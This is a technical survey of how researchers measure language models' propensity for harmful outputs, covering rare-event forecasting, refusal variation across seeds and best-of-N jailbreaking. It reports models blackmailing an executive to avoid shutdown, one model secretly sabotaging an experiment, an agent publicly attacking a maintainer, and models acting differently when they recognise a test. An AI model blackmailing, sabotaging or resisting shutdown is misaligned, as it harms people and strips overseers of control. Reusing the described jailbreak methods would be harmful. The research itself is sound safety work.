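If a glass breaks at a tap and a block breaks only under a hammer, every blow that breaks the block also breaks the glass, so the glass is more fragile however the blows are weighted. The weights matter only when each object survives something that breaks the other. In the following invented example, one model often gives in to plain harmful requests, like the glass, and the other resists them but has a weak spot, like the concrete block.

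| Harmful requests counted | Glass-like model | Block-like model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 1% | 0.01% |
| Requests using the best known jailbreak only | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary use: 1 request in 1,000 uses the jailbreak | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Attack: half of requests use the jailbreak | 5.5% | 45% |

In ordinary use, the glass-like model is about ten times as disposed to cause harm as the block-like model. Under attack, the block-like model is about eight times as disposed as the glass-like one. The block-like model becomes the more disposed of the two once more than about 1.2% of requests use the jailbreak. Neither model itself changes, so which one is safer depends on how they are used.

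A company estimating how many harmful outputs its service will produce needs to weight prompts by how often they occur in ordinary use. For a harm so severe that one success is too many, the highest value of *d*(*x*) matters more, although it doesn't reflect how hard it is for an attacker to find the right prompt. The weights for attacks are the hardest to estimate because attackers adapt. When somebody publishes the block-like model's jailbreak, the jailbreak's share of requests rises, and the model becomes more dangerous even though its parameters haven't changed.

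It is also unclear how large the average must be before a model counts as disposed to cause harm. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile object might break 70% of the time when someone drops it, but in under 1% of all situations, because it spends most of its time in a cupboard. A very low overall rate can therefore accompany a strong disposition in a few circumstances.

### One harmful output in a million conversations

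Low rates of harmful outputs also matter because so many people use these models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose each has ten conversations a week and one conversation in a million leads to a harmful output. Their 12 billion conversations would then lead to 12,000 harmful outputs every week, although the average user would encounter one only about every 1,900 years.

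An ordinary safety test would almost certainly miss harmful outputs this rare. A tester who sampled 1,000 conversations from the same traffic would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful output. Seeing none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 36 million harmful outputs a week. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need about 3 million conversations.

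The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. A rate of one in a million could mean that one conversation in a million contains a prompt that always produces harmful output, or that one in a thousand contains a prompt that does so once in a thousand attempts. A developer could block a single prompt that always produces harmful output, but would probably have to retrain the model if many prompts each did so rarely.

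Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for predicting the worst prompts in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They work with a query's elicitation probability, which is *d*(*x*) for that query. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the kind expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
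2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far ends of very different distributions take one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share above a given score decreases roughly in a straight line as the score rises.

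Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the method predicts 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A test that tried 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly find no harmful output, even though the worst query in 100,000 would produce one about once in ten attempts.

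Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes much less computation than sampling whole replies and judging them.

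The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, as the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

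A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 full replies to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts apply only to queries like those in the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to 12 billion conversations would mean extrapolating by a factor of 12 million. The method is far more convincing as a warning that a clean test result may not hold in deployment than as an exact forecast for a service of that size.

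### Newer estimates and searches for natural prompts

Measuring *p* for a single query can take many samples. If a prompt leads to harm once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 500 replies has about a 95% chance of seeing no harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such a probability from 500 samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. They sample replies from the unsafe version, then correct for how much more likely each reply is from that version than from the original. If half the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely as it would be from the original, the original's rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

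This technique, importance sampling, depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harm as the original. It tends to underestimate the risk if the original has a way of causing harm that the unsafe version rarely uses. Altering the internal activity also requires access to the model itself, which most outside testers of commercial services lack. To estimate rates across many prompts, OpenAI has simulated deployment with realistic traffic, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this too becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

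Another approach is to search for the prompts directly. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in another model, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has since trained agents to write realistic prompts that bring out strange behaviour in open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes an accompanying measure, the propensity bound, which gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies fit a written description.

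The prompts need to be realistic because a search can otherwise find weaknesses that no user would ever encounter. Jones and colleagues raise this objection to search methods in general, and add that a search can also miss a common failure by looking in the wrong place. A successful search shows that *d*(*x*) is high for some prompt, but not how much weight that prompt deserves.

### The blackmail experiments

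Researchers disagreed about this after Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an AI system with control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon. None of the prompts contained a request for blackmail, though in the main version the system prompt included an instruction to serve American interests, which the fictional company was moving away from.

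The researchers ran each model 100 times in each version. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a search for certain phrases to determine whether each reply was blackmail. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
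| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 0% |

No single number could summarise these results. GPT-4.1 was more disposed to blackmail than Claude Opus 3 when the models had a conflicting goal, but less disposed when they faced only the threat of replacement. A zero in the last column also doesn't show that a model would never blackmail, since a model with a 3% rate would still produce no blackmail in 100 runs about one time in 20.

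Anthropic disclosed that its researchers revised the prompts repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely in Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. They also closed off the alternatives by writing into the scenario that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Kyle's possible successors agreed with him.

Summerfield and colleagues objected that experiments built in this way show that models can produce blackmail but provide little evidence of their propensity to do so. They compared these experiments to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues also compared a language model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage does not predict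 their behavior at home.

They are right about prevalence. Revising a prompt until it produces blackmail means searching for a context where *d*(*x*) is high, so the resulting 96% is closer to a worst case than to an average. More runs of the same prompt would only give a more precise estimate of *d*(*x*) for that prompt.

It is harder to argue that heavy prompt design fully explains the result. The blackmail disappeared in versions that kept the affair and the email account but had no threat or conflicting goal, so the threat and the conflict probably caused it, not just the tempting information. Prompts tuned on two Claude models also produced a 96% blackmail rate in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they didn't just exploit a quirk of Claude. They may still have exploited something the models share, such as training data that includes many thrillers.

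Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied to such criticism by saying that the experiments were meant only as an existence proof. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, quotes this reply and largely accepts it. On this view, the experiments refute the claim that current safety training reliably prevents seriously harmful actions, but they don't show why models take such actions. The cause could be anything from role-play to reasoning that an AI needs to keep running to achieve its goals. The post also quotes a critic, writing as nostalgebraist, who finds the scenario so bizarre that it's unclear what a real equivalent would be, or whether the behaviour would be wrong there.

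The existence proof and the objection about prevalence are compatible, because the existence proof concerns the highest values of *d*(*x*) and the objection concerns a weighted average. The comparison with an actor counts against inferring an intention more than against inferring a disposition, because an agent with a working email account, unlike an actor with a prop gun, can make a real threat while playing a role. Predicting such harm requires estimating how often real circumstances would resemble the script closely enough to prompt the same behavior.

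A model's behavior could also depend on whether it treats the situation as real. In one variation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was simply performing for its testers. However, the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so whatever led it to that conclusion may also have affected whether it blackmailed.

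### Later experiments on propensity

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail test. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising the test, although interfering with its internal activity could also have had other effects.

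Anthropic knew of no comparable real case in June 2025, but Lynch and colleagues now cite one. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an AI agent can try to coerce someone outside a scenario that researchers have tuned to produce coercion.

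In new simulated scenarios, the same team found large differences between models. In one scenario, an AI laboratory planned an experiment that the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures, because they developed the scenario using only some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%.

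Other researchers have tried to avoid heavy prompting. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents realistic computer tasks in which breaking an instruction would help them reach a goal or keep running. It varied factors such as monitoring, the stakes, the clarity of the instructions and whether an honest route was available. Most of the models broke instructions in this way, but rarely. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks for 84.9%. An average over all models and tasks would hide both facts, and leaving out those three tasks would have removed most of the evidence.

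*Propensity Inference* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compared how well 12 features of the environment predicted unauthorised behaviour. Six were strategic, such as a threat of replacement, and six were not, such as irrelevant filler text. The two groups predicted the behaviour about equally well, and strategic features did not become more important in more capable models. It is therefore risky to infer self-preservation from a harmful action just because the scenario contained a threat.

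A more ambitious idea is to predict behaviour in new circumstances instead of averaging over old ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each model a position *θ* on a scale, such as risk aversion, and each task a range from *b*₁ to *b*₂ within which a model is likely to succeed:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*₁)) × σ(*a*(*b*₂ − *θ*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets how steep it is, and *A* scales the highest probability to 1. Success becomes unlikely when the model has either too little or too much of the trait. For example, suppose a model that prefers red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

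The researchers successfully predicted behaviour on some tasks from positions they had estimated on others, and their predictions improved when they added measures of capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits. In the original study, the researchers used prompts to push models up and down the scales, so each position describes a model together with its instructions. They used easy multiple-choice questions about colour preference, risk, sociability and answering beyond one's knowledge. Predicting an output that occurs once in a million conversations would be a much larger extrapolation.

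## How refusals vary with the sampling seed and the training run

Chance affects a model's refusals during both sampling and training. The sampling seed determines which reply the model gives on each attempt, and the training seed helps determine *d*(*x*), the probability of a harmful reply to prompt *x*. Researchers can study the effect of the sampling seed by resending the same prompt, but to study the effect of the training seed they have to retrain the model, which takes far more compute.

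### Sending the same request 20 times

In a study revised in October 2026, Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two public test sets and contained no jailbreaks. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each, giving 70,080 replies. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to classify each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

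Larsen measured consistency with a stability index for each request:

stability index = replies with the most common label / all replies

If a model refuses 13 times, helps partly 5 times and complies twice, the index is 13/20, or 0.65. Larsen counted a request as unstable if its index was below 0.8.

| Model | Label changed in 20 replies | Unstable | Label changed in 5 replies at temperature 0 | Label changed in 5 replies at temperature 1 |
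|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. These shares depend partly on how many replies Larsen collected, and would keep rising with more. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time has a 23% chance of getting mixed labels in 5 replies and a 64% chance in 20. Many of the changes were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

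Instability was highest for borderline requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, with an average index of 0.568. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable, and their average index was 0.990. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance about self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. But 22% of the requests about hacking were also unstable, so copyright doesn't explain all of the instability.

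Raising the temperature made replies less consistent, but it did not clearly make them more harmful on average. Larsen's models complied least often at temperature 1, perhaps because more of their replies were incoherent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found a small increase in one model's failure rate, from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, when the same prompts were sent 100 times at each temperature.

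### How much of the change comes from the judge

Some labels changed because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for 9 of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 requests to change labels on that model at temperature zero. The true number is probably higher, because this check misses the judge's errors when the replies differ even slightly. At the same rate, the judge would change the labels of about 51 of all 876 requests, although requests that get identical replies may not be typical. Llama 3.1 gave five identical replies to each of 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for only 1 of them.

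Larsen also had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge the replies from two of the models. The share of requests that changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to judge error. Judges tend to disagree about borderline replies, and a model whose answers really vary may produce many of those.

A benchmark's average score can be fairly repeatable even when its verdict on a particular prompt is not, because changes in single verdicts can largely cancel out. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that across repeated runs at temperature zero, only 12% to 58% of replies were identical and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. The study's main measure of harm moved by 0.01 to 0.06 between runs.

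### What repeated attempts at one prompt add up to

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The next table uses this formula to show how many attempts a user needs.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
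| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirmed this pattern for individual jailbreak prompts, where the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many prompts can fall much more slowly, because the most resistant prompts increasingly dominate it. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, but a user who rewords the request between attempts may change it each time.

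In Larsen's study, 454 combinations of model and request produced at least one compliant reply. Among these, the median expected number of attempts until compliance was 2. In the other 87% of combinations, the model never complied in 20 replies. Twenty replies are too few to show that those requests are safe, because zero compliant replies out of 20 is compatible with an average compliance rate of up to about 14%.

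Sampling many more replies changes the estimate of which requests a model will answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment with 313 harmful queries and no jailbreaks. The researchers took one reply to each query at temperature zero, then 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1.

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, one reply each | Queries with a harmful reply, 10,000 replies each |
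|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals were therefore very likely but not certain. The judge's errors also matter more with so many replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of the queries that got only safe replies. Only 17.9% of Olmo's queries had a flagged reply, which suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than this, at least for that model.

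The same formula limits what a test can show when it finds no harmful replies. If *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 replies is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no harm in 300 replies can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For *n* replies, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success, so 300 harmless replies in a test don't show that another 300 attempts would be safe.

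The limit applies only to what the tester sampled. If the tester sends one prompt 300 times, the limit is on how often that prompt produces harm. With 300 randomly chosen prompts sent once each, the limit is on the average rate over prompts of that kind, and some of those prompts could still produce harm half the time.

### Training the same model again

The formula takes *p* as fixed, but a model with different weights would have a different *p*. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much *p* changes when researchers train a model again on the same data. Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant.

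The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose 25 data recipes, which are collections of pretraining text with particular rules for filtering and mixing it.
2. For each recipe, they took three published base models with 1 billion parameters. These differed only in the pretraining seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. They gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. This produced 150 models.
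4. They sampled 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts at temperature 1. A classifier called WildGuard judged which replies were refusals.

Each model then had a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one for each prompt. The researchers calculated the correlation between the lists of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that the rates in the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

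Random sampling lowers these correlations, because 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues adjusted for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

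A model's reliability is the correlation we would expect between the rates from two separate sets of 20 of its replies. The researchers estimated it by correlating the rates from the model's odd-numbered replies with those from its even-numbered replies, then adjusting because each half contains only ten replies. In an invented example, the halves correlate at 0.90, which gives a reliability of 2 × 0.90 / (1 + 0.90), or about 0.95. If two models both have this reliability and their measured correlation is 0.77, the corrected correlation is about 0.81.

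| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two models with the same base model were vulnerable to almost exactly the same prompts. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation between the two models' vulnerability to each prompt by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. The drop from a new pretraining run was nearly the same when the researchers used different safety data, at 0.178 compared with 0.175.

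Chance in pretraining therefore affected which jailbreaks worked, but the prompts mattered a great deal too. Largely the same prompts were hard to refuse even for models with different data and different pretraining runs, with a correlation of 0.779. These models also had the same architecture and safety training, which may explain part of the similarity. Based on the squared correlations, one model's rates predict about 97% of the variation across prompts for a model with the same base model, 66% for one from another run on the same data, and 61% for one with different data.

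Repeating a training run with the same seed didn't reproduce the original model, probably because small differences in the chips' arithmetic grow during training. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model two more times from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The models built on these runs correlated at only 0.844 with one another and with those built on the original, much closer to 0.811 than to 0.984. A developer who records the training seed may therefore still be unable to recreate the model that produced a harmful output.

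### Which prompts work and how often the model refuses

These differences can change which attack looks most effective. The test prompts included 91 attack templates, reusable texts that an attacker wraps around a harmful request. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs whose base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, their order reversed on a model from a second pretraining run about a quarter of the time.

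Strong jailbreaks usually remained strong across training runs, however. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on another. When the second model came from a different run on the same data, the prompts worked about 93% as often as on the first. An attacker who found a good prompt on one model would therefore lose little by using it on a model from another run, but a researcher who ranked attacks using only one run could easily get the order wrong.

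Two models can also refuse equally often while failing on different prompts, just as two students can get the same test score with different wrong answers. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed each model's average non-refusal rate separately and split the variance between models into three parts:

- 49% came from the data recipe, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%.
- 32% came from the pretraining run, with an interval of 16% to 59%.
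- 19% came from the post-training seed, with an interval of 11% to 37%.

The data thus affected how often a model failed much more than which prompts it failed on. About half of the variation in failure rate between models still came from chance in training rather than the choice of data. The intervals are too wide to show whether the data or the pretraining run mattered more. The sampling seed accounts for almost none of the variation because averaging each model's failure rate over about 64,000 replies removes most of the sampling noise.

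The differences between recipes were also small, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points across the average rates for the 25 recipes. A single model was typically 3.44 points away from its recipe's average, so comparing two recipes by testing one model from each would put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Testing three base models from each recipe would reduce the typical error to 1.99 points.

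A non-refusal is not always a harmful output, since a small model can fail to refuse and still give useless instructions. WildGuard also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but checking them reduced the estimate to 27.8%. To test whether these errors explained the main result, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. In their labels, the correlation was also higher between models with the same base model. The difference was 0.156, with a wide interval of 0.036 to 0.294.

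### Chance and data in later training

Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), which adds another random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions without any safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

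Fraser and colleagues sampled those replies at temperature 0.7, so the 9-point gap includes sampling noise as well as differences in training. Scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero, where sampling plays almost no part. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied.

Differences from pretraining can also remain hidden until later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made several copies of a partly pretrained model and gave each different text for the last 1% of its pretraining. After the first stage of post-training, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained all the copies on the same examples of preferred and rejected replies. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had last seen ordinary web text, and by 24.0 in the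 one that had last seen safety-related text. This is not an effect of chance, because the data differed on purpose, but it shows that two models can refuse about equally often and still respond differently to the same later training.

### What a share of the variation means

Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in outputs comes from the model, the prompt and resampling, which means giving the same model the same prompt again. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They worded the request in 10 ways and collected 100 replies to each version from each model.

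| What they measured | Model | Prompt | Interaction | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of the ideas | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 11% | 34% |

Both rows come from the same experiment, but the prompt's share is 36% for originality and only 4% for the number of ideas. The prompts differed in how strongly they encouraged original ideas, and none was designed to change the number of ideas. The task was also harmless, so neither row shows what the shares would be for refusals.

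The share of variance attributed to chance also depends on the scale used to measure it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 69% of the variance in whether a jailbreak attempt succeeds to which harmful behaviour the attacker requests. Its statistical model measures differences in log-odds. On that scale, the variance left for chance is π²/3, or about 3.29, by definition, in any study that uses this method. The variance between behaviours was 2.73², or about 7.45, and 7.45 / (7.45 + 3.29) is 69%.

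The judge can also account for much of the variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed the uncertainty in the average score on a safety test with three AI judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of it, and their disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7%. Changes in the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. A study with only one judge could not detect either the differences between judges or their disagreements about particular replies.

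Such shares describe the variation among the cases in a study, not the causes of a single case, as Lewontin argued about genes and environment. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the 49% share for data depends on how much the 25 recipes differed. If the recipes' effects had been spread twice as widely and nothing else had changed, the share would have been about 79%. Every model in the main comparison got the same safety data, so differences in safety data account for none of the variation, however important safety training is.

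### Whether the results apply to larger models

The largest models that Chang and colleagues tested had 1 billion parameters and did not go through the reinforcement learning stages that often complete post-training. With one data recipe, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. The effect persisted across a nearly sevenfold range of sizes, but that range is too narrow to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger. More extensive safety training might make separate runs more alike, or it might leave only a few weaknesses that differ from run to run.

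Evidence is lacking mainly because repeating a pretraining run takes so much computing. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip. They know of no earlier study that repeated a whole pretraining run to compare which jailbreaks work.

Fine-tuning takes less compute, so researchers have tested the effect of its random seed on much larger models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters to write insecure code, using two seeds for each model. This training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. One of those three had 70 billion parameters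 and another had 671 billion, so chance in training can matter in large models too. However, both seeds moved the score in the same direction in all three, so counting only significant results exaggerates the difference between seeds.

The sampling seed may matter less for newer models, at least with ordinary test prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a screening of 7,664 public prompts on six models, including Claude Opus 5. The screening found only 9 to 144 prompts per model that sometimes led to a refusal and sometimes to compliance. These counts are far lower than Larsen's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. More than three quarters of the screened prompts were benign, and the screening began with a single reply to each, which could easily miss a model that complies once in 100 attempts.

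## Best-of-N jailbreaking and what repeated attempts show

Sending one prompt repeatedly measures *d*(*x*) for that prompt alone. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a program repeatedly sends a harmful request with new, small random changes to its wording each time, until a judge labels a reply harmful or the program has made N attempts. Researchers introduced the method as an attack, but the number of attempts before the first success also gives a rough estimate of how probable a harmful reply is across many versions of the same request.

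*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the result is informative only if the attempts differ in wording or in the random draw. In Best-of-N jailbreaking both usually change at once, so measuring the effect of each requires further experiments.

### The original experiment

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested eight text models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each request, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked every one it flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. The table gives the attack success rate for six of the models.

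| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each of the 159 requests once in its plain form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. A tester could therefore correctly report 0.6%, 41% or 78% for the same version of Claude, depending on the number and kind of attempts.

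The method also worked on requests made through images or speech. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Hughes and colleagues reported that it could jailbreak the reasoning model o1 as well. All of these models date from 2024, so the success rates are now out of date, but the experiments on why the method worked remain more relevant.

### Separating the wording from the random draw

Hughes and colleagues repeated the test with one source of variation removed at a time.

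| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same plain request each time | Almost no gain from repeating, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Some gain |
| New wording each time | Large gain | Largest gain |

With 500 attempts at temperature 1, new wordings succeeded on 24% of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times as many as repeating the same wording. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ratio was 3.5 for one model and 22 for the other, but it isn't clear which is which because the preprint's text and table appear to swap them.

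Removing the random draw made less difference. With up to 10,000 new wordings per request, lowering the temperature to zero reduced the success rate by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). At temperature zero, only rounding differences can make identical prompts produce different outputs, and the researchers considered this effect small, so most of the successes at that setting must have come from the changes in wording.

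That result doesn't show how the two combine at temperature 1. To find out, the researchers took prompts that had produced a harmful reply and sent each one 100 more times.

| Model | Harmful replies when resent at temperature 1 | Harmful replies when resent at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 28% |
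| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 15% |

The preprint's text and captions give conflicting averages for this experiment, but the values for the six models average 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0.

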